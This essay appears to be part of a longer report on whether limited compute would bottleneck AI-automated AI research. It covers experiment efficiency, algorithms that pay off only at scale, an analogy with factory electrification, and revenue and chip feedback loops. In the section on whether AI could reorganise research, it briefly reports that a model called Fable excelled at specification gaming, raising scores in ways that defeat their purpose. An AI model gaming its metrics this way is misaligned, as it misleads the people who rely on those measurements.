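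These figures leave out later tests at larger scale and failed attempts that never appeared in a paper. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop new ones has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar improved only 1.3-fold. But the leading companies had plenty of compute during this period, so the growth may reflect how much researchers had more than how much they needed.

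Small runs can also be misleading. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a scaling law that implied that developers should put most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Two years later, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and data should grow together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later research traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the first study, and estimates that the correction improved efficiency 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 training runs. A small error in a fitted formula grows as the formula is extrapolated further, so a company that relies on small experiments still needs an occasional large one to check them.

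### Choosing, checking and stopping experiments

A team can also save compute by running fewer uninformative experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, better choice and interpretation of experiments cut the chip time needed for a given result by more than half.

Anthropic has tested a related skill, choosing the next step in a research project. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred those of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the result does not show that AI has better judgement overall. A model that prevented some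 of these detours would still avoid any experiments that researchers would have run during them.

Choosing better ideas to test can save at most the compute now spent on bad ones. If one idea in ten works and every test uses the same amount of compute, perfect foresight would reduce testing tenfold. This assumes that researchers can judge each idea separately. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to language models, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Researchers therefore also have to test some combinations, and ten possible changes can be combined in 1,024 ways.

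Crashes and bugs waste chip time. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken two to three days of work. OpenAI reports that its agents excel at troubleshooting research systems. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Neither company says how much chip time was saved. If failed runs take up 20% of a company's experimental compute, eliminating them allows at most 25% more experiments.

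Stopping weak experiments early could save more compute. Suppose a team has 16 ideas. It trains each for a sixteenth of a full run, keeps the better half, trains those up to an eighth, and keeps halving the number of ideas and doubling the length of training until one idea completes its run. This takes as much compute as three full runs, instead of 16. With 1,024 ideas, it takes only as much as six. But the first cut then comes after a thousandth of a run, when a good idea that starts slowly looks like a bad one. Barnett expects researchers who are short of compute to stop runs earlier and make them smaller, but does not measure how much either change would save.

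These savings overlap, because a team that chooses its ideas well has fewer bad runs to stop. Multiplying them together would overstate the total.

### Faster code and work that needs few experiments

Faster training code lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, up to the limit set by the chips' top speed. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of a sample training program depended on inefficiencies in the starting code, which a skilled person could make four times as fast in four to eight hours. Gains are much smaller where experts have already optimised the code. Cunningham and Shetty describe an AI system that beat the best human versions of one program for AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, by more than 15%.

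AI can also make more kinds of chip usable. In a video for investors, transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic says that earlier moves to new chips took dozens of engineers months, whereas the model Mythos moved Claude to AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. The claim comes from a company selling its shares, and the faster move mainly saves people's time. It adds experiments only if the company can get AMD chips that it could not have used before.

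Some research needs hardly any experiments. Forethought argues that compute can block an acceleration only if every route to better AI needs large experiments, because researchers will otherwise take the least restricted route. They might write better software around a finished model or use AI to produce training data. Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took negligible computation. They rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so nobody had to train a model to check that it still learned properly. Some still required many chips for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a way to spread a model's memory across chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

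Each of these routes has a limit. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pretraining data brings a one-time gain, but that companies may be able to keep expanding post-training data, with AI helping to design the tasks. Testing whether the new data helps still requires training a model on it. In Prime Intellect's optimiser contest, where agents worked without internet access, no run produced a fundamentally new method. If agents find only variations on known methods, concentrating them on the kinds of research that need the fewest resources would exhaust the gains from those variations sooner.

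Forethought points out that enough AI systems could, in principle, simulate an experiment by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their reasoning. It offers this as proof that thinking can replace compute, not as a practical method. With a fixed stock of chips, the method would be far too inefficient. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce each token (a word or part of one), so a single multiplication done this way would take hundreds of billions of times as much computation as doing it directly. AI reasoning also runs on chips, so it saves compute only when it uses less than the experiment it replaces.

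### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments can guide research only if good algorithms look good at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that this was only partly true of the most valuable algorithms of the past decade.

In one study, researchers removed recent improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

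To find the missing gains, they trained models of different sizes with fewer than 30 million parameters. They compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, its predecessor in language research. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a lenient error target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 implies a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction.

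For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold over eleven years, which is a doubling every two and a half years. When measured on training runs that grew over time, efficiency doubled about every eleven months.

Some of the faster progress came from running the same algorithms on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each input. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM appears to grow by 63% a year as training runs get larger, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer is about twofold at every size. If training compute stopped growing, this kind of apparent progress would stop immediately.

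The finding weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion less than it first appears to. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing could still do very large training runs, and a new architecture as good as the Transformer would bring its full benefit at that size. Gundlach and colleagues also saw the Transformer's advantage growing with scale in models that were tiny by current standards, which suggests that researchers could look for the same pattern in new algorithms with little compute. But their estimate of the exact gain at 2023 scale is extrapolated far beyond their largest runs, and their study leaves out post-training, including the reasoning methods behind much recent progress.

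In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. In their extreme case, capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so with a fixed T it can never exceed T². But they argue that the growing supply of chips may have led researchers to algorithms of this kind. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have no reason to look for algorithms that need more compute than it has, and could not test them. It might instead develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever prices and shortages make worthwhile.

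Small-scale results give their reply some support. The time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year, although GPT-2 was a very modest target by 2026. One advance came from the NanoGPT speedrun, where a new optimiser called Muon cut the record time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, after adding a fix for an instability that appeared only in larger training runs.

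Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason not to project the past pattern onto a company with fixed chips, but they cannot show that the alternative algorithms exist. Academic researchers have been short of chips for years, yet Gundlach and colleagues still find slow progress in the smallest models. Many academics may have worked on methods meant for larger models, or good small-scale algorithms may be hard to find.

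### The electrification of factories

The best-known case of a slow reorganisation followed by large gains is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until around 1920.

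Many factory owners first used electricity to turn the shafts and belts that had carried power from a steam engine to every machine. This saved some energy, but the machines stayed where the shafts could reach them. Later, owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David attributed roughly half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

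In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) explain why such a period can look worse than it is. Companies spend money and staff time on redesigning their work, and official statistics count the cost but miss much of the know-how that results. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the know-how raises output. After correcting for investments of this kind connected with research, software and computer hardware, they estimate that American productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

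An AI company could follow a similar curve. Suppose it spends a fifth of its research effort for six months on developing better small-scale tests, and afterwards progresses 1.5 times as fast as before. After six months it is 1.2 months behind where it would have been, and it needs another 2.4 months to catch up. Anyone who measured only the first six months would conclude that the extra thinking had achieved nothing. A company that had run into a permanent bottleneck could show the same early figures, so a disappointing start is not evidence that a surge will follow.

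AI research in 2026 resembles the factories that had changed their source of power but not their layout. Agents have taken over much of the coding, and researchers have used the time saved to run more experiments. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, although its supply of chips had also grown. METR (2026) found a similar tendency in a two-hour exercise in which three of its researchers acted out a future working day, pretending to have AI that could complete 200-hour tasks. Instead of developing ideas for days in advance, they had the imaginary agents build a rough version immediately. That makes sense if compute is plentiful but is wasteful if it is scarce. As long as companies keep adding chips, it is hard to tell from their behaviour how far they could economise on compute.

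The comparison with factory electrification is weaker on speed. A factory owner had little reason to abandon a building and a steam engine that still worked, so the change took decades. Research methods consist mostly of software and habits, which a company can replace without waiting for anything to wear out.

The electrification analogy also fails in ways that favour the sceptics. Farsighted engineers around 1900 already expected electricity to transform factories, and an owner could see whether a new layout worked. But nobody knows in advance which small experiments will predict the behaviour of a frontier model. To find out, a company has to compare small runs with large ones, which uses the input it is trying to save. Electrification is famous because it succeeded. It shows that a large gain can arrive decades late, but not how often a technology with poor early results goes on to produce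 one.

### Whether AI could carry out the reorganisation

Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could redesign their own work in days or weeks, in which case the difference between short-run and long-run substitution would hardly matter. Some changes could be that quick. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research systems. Within a week, the affected training experiments on those models had 59% fewer chips assigned to them, and work on other models had taken up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers clearly had other uses for the chips ready, but this was an easier test than having to manage with fewer chips overall.

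Agents were not yet reorganising research themselves. High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's research agents produced. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

Newer models may be better suited to redesigning research. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable added new ideas to an existing program. Fable also excelled at specification gaming, or raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. This is a particular danger for a company that replaces large experiments with small ones, because it relies on the small ones to measure the right thing.

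Some parts of the reorganisation would probably take much longer than others. Agents could speed up code, catch bugs and stop weak runs within days, since the results are visible almost at once. If Trammell is right that coordinating many agents is a technology in its own right, methods that depend on thousands of them working together would take longer. Learning to trust small experiments could take longest, because every check against a frontier model has to wait for a training run. If a company needed three such checks in a row and each run took three months, that part would take at least nine months, however fast its AI researchers could think.

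## Adding more computing power

A company that can't run enough experiments can also get more chips. The calculations so far mostly held the stock of chips fixed because expanding it takes much longer than changing software. Over several years, however, better AI can add computing power by earning revenue that pays for more chips and by helping engineers design and produce better ones.

### Revenue and better chips

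The revenue loop starts when a more capable model attracts customers. The company spends the income on chips and uses them for experiments and larger training runs, which produce a better model to sell. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. The loop can run even if AI has not raised national output, because one company can outbid others for chips.

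According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so a leading company could increase its computing power for a while by taking over chips that now do other work. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million, so even obtaining all the others would have increased its computing power only about ninefold.

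AI companies' spending on chips doesn't closely track their revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that these companies get most of their money from investors, so they can expand long before the income arrives but may have to stop expanding if investors lose confidence. They also have to order computing capacity before they know how much their customers will want. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's servers fell behind demand in the spring, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. Serving more customers brings in money for research, but it also takes chips that research could have used.

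In the chip loop, AI either improves chip designs, so that each chip has more computing power, or makes factories more productive, so that they make more chips. Better designs can take effect sooner because existing factories can often make them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

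### The delay at each stage

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a company needs to expand its computing power at different scales. The table adds two software stages for comparison.

| Stage | Investment | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Using improved software in research | – | almost none |
| Training a new model | – | 3 months or more |
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
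| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the delay. Investors are likely to fund one step, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next, rather than commit a trillion dollars at once. Epoch therefore expected the first trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend implied.

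Companies have since built data centres faster than this forecast assumed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. OpenAI's spending on computing power is growing about threefold a year, compared with the 2.2-fold growth in the forecast. Neither figure covers chip factories, where the delays are longest.

### Weak loops that reinforce each other

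*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the software, chip and revenue loops can together make progress accelerate even if each is too weak to do so alone. In the paper's model, progress in one research sector, such as software, makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. Growth accelerates if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research.

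In an invented example with two sectors, a 1% gain in software leads to a further 0.6% gain in software and a 0.5% gain in computing power. A 1% gain in computing power leads to a 0.6% gain in software and a further 0.4% gain in computing power. The software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the chip loop 0.4, both below the threshold of 1. The table shows the effects of an initial 1% gain in software over successive rounds.

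| Round | Software gain with chips fixed (%) | Software gain with both loops (%) | Gain in computing power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 1.35 |

With chips fixed, the gains die out. With both loops, they shrink at first and then grow by almost 6% a round. Two loops that are each below 1 accelerate together if the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of their shortfalls from 1. Here the product of the cross-effects is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the product of the shortfalls is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If a 1% gain in software raised computing power by only 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the product of the cross-effects would be 0.18 and the gains would die out.

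Delays do not change this condition, but they greatly slow the acceleration. If every effect in the example took three months, the growth rate would double about every three years. If the effects on computing power took two years instead, the growth rate would double about every 12 years.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research goes well beyond what METR found at Anthropic in October. An advanced chip factory takes only a little less than six years to build, so unless AI shortened construction, most of the extra computing power in that time would have to come from existing factories and better designs.

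Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to a model that can describe either the whole economy or one AI company. Progress accelerates if three strengths add up to more than 1:

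- the core loop from better algorithms to more capable AI and back
- the loop in which revenue pays for training compute and data
- the loop in which revenue pays for experiments and for running AI researchers.

They leave estimating the loops' strengths to future work, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Each year, revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold and the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points, so each point has come with roughly 7% more revenue. If all of that growth came from better models, the training-compute part of the second loop would have a strength of about 0.5. If compute has a weight of two-thirds in research and the returns to research are 1, the third loop would have a strength of about 0.3. The core loop adds between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on how Anthropic's reported fourfold productivity gain translates into research effort. The total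 would be between 1.0 and 1.4, although no single loop reaches 1.

A total near 1 is partly built into this calculation, because any company that grows at a steady exponential rate will get a total of about 1 if all its growth is attributed to the loops. Some of the revenue surely came from customers who were slow to adopt models that already existed. The estimate is better evidence that the revenue loops could be as strong as the core loop than that the total exceeds 1.

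### How fast computing power is growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. A newer, lower estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

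The older figure measures the total stock of chips and the newer one measures additions to it. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had only recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no sales of it by the end of July.

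The leading developers' use of computing power is growing faster than the market. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can grow faster than the world's supply for some years by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

New hardware also increases the number of AI researchers faster than the number of experiments they can run, if experiments depend on raw computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The imbalance is smaller in reinforcement learning, where much of an experiment consists of running a model.

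### What could slow the growth

Chip production is the most immediate limit, because demand still exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the limit on production in 2025 to advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and to high-bandwidth memory, rather than to the processors. Manufacturers could therefore increase output by expanding packaging and memory production, without building new processor factories, until the processors became the limit.

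Power supply has so far kept up at the largest data centres. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months over about the same period. These figures imply that computing power per unit of electricity rose by about 40% a year at the record sites, which slowed the growth in their demand for power.

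Capital may become a tighter limit. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, spending must almost double annually for the computing power added each year to grow 2.5-fold. American investment would then reach about 10% of today's GDP within three years. Cunningham and colleagues describe this danger as running out of GDP. AI could ease it by making the economy grow faster, but in a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

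According to The Information, capital is already replacing computing power as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and puts the investment needed by 2030 at up to $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The two views are compatible, since investors may fund one successful company's next expansion but refuse to fund several more years of such growth across the industry.

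Local opposition to data centres is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The AI industry now invests nearly $1 trillion a year, more than ten times that amount. So far, opposition has probably affected where companies build more than how much they build, but delays matter more when a company is waiting for a particular site to start its next training run.

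### Effects on the pace of progress

If a lack of chips stalls an acceleration, new chips can restart progress but may not make it accelerate. Suppose AI researchers are so abundant that only experiments limit research. If experimental compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the returns to research are 1, growth in algorithmic efficiency also settles at 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues use for the years before AI helped much. For progress to speed up again, the supply of chips has to grow faster than before, or better algorithms have to allow more experiments per chip.

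The new chips also wouldn't allow more near-frontier experiments if a company used them all for larger training runs. Because each new data centre adds a lot of computing power at once, progress might jump when one opens and then slow until the next one does.

A slowdown in the growth of computing power would have the opposite effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model that leaves out research labour. In this model, halving the growth of a company's research and development compute also halves the growth of its algorithmic efficiency and of the length of the tasks its AI can complete.

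The paper applies this to OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which computing power grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under these projections, AI reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years, because AI reaches that level later, after more years of slow growth.

The paper also compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. As the theory predicts, task length rose with training compute at about the same rate in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. This test supports the assumed link between training compute and ability, but it does not rule out that labour also contributes to better algorithms. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributes most of the recent acceleration to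 AI, suggests that it does.

An appendix to the paper adds human labour to the model. Suppose labour has a weight of one-third in research, the returns to research are 1, and labour and computing power both triple each year. If growth in computing power then halves (on a logarithmic scale) while labour keeps tripling, AI's abilities improve 42% more slowly instead of 50%. To make up the whole loss, labour would have to grow about 47-fold a year. AI agents might supply that much labour for a year or two, but they run on the same chips. The calculation sets σ between labour and experiments to 1, and a lower σ would require even more labour.
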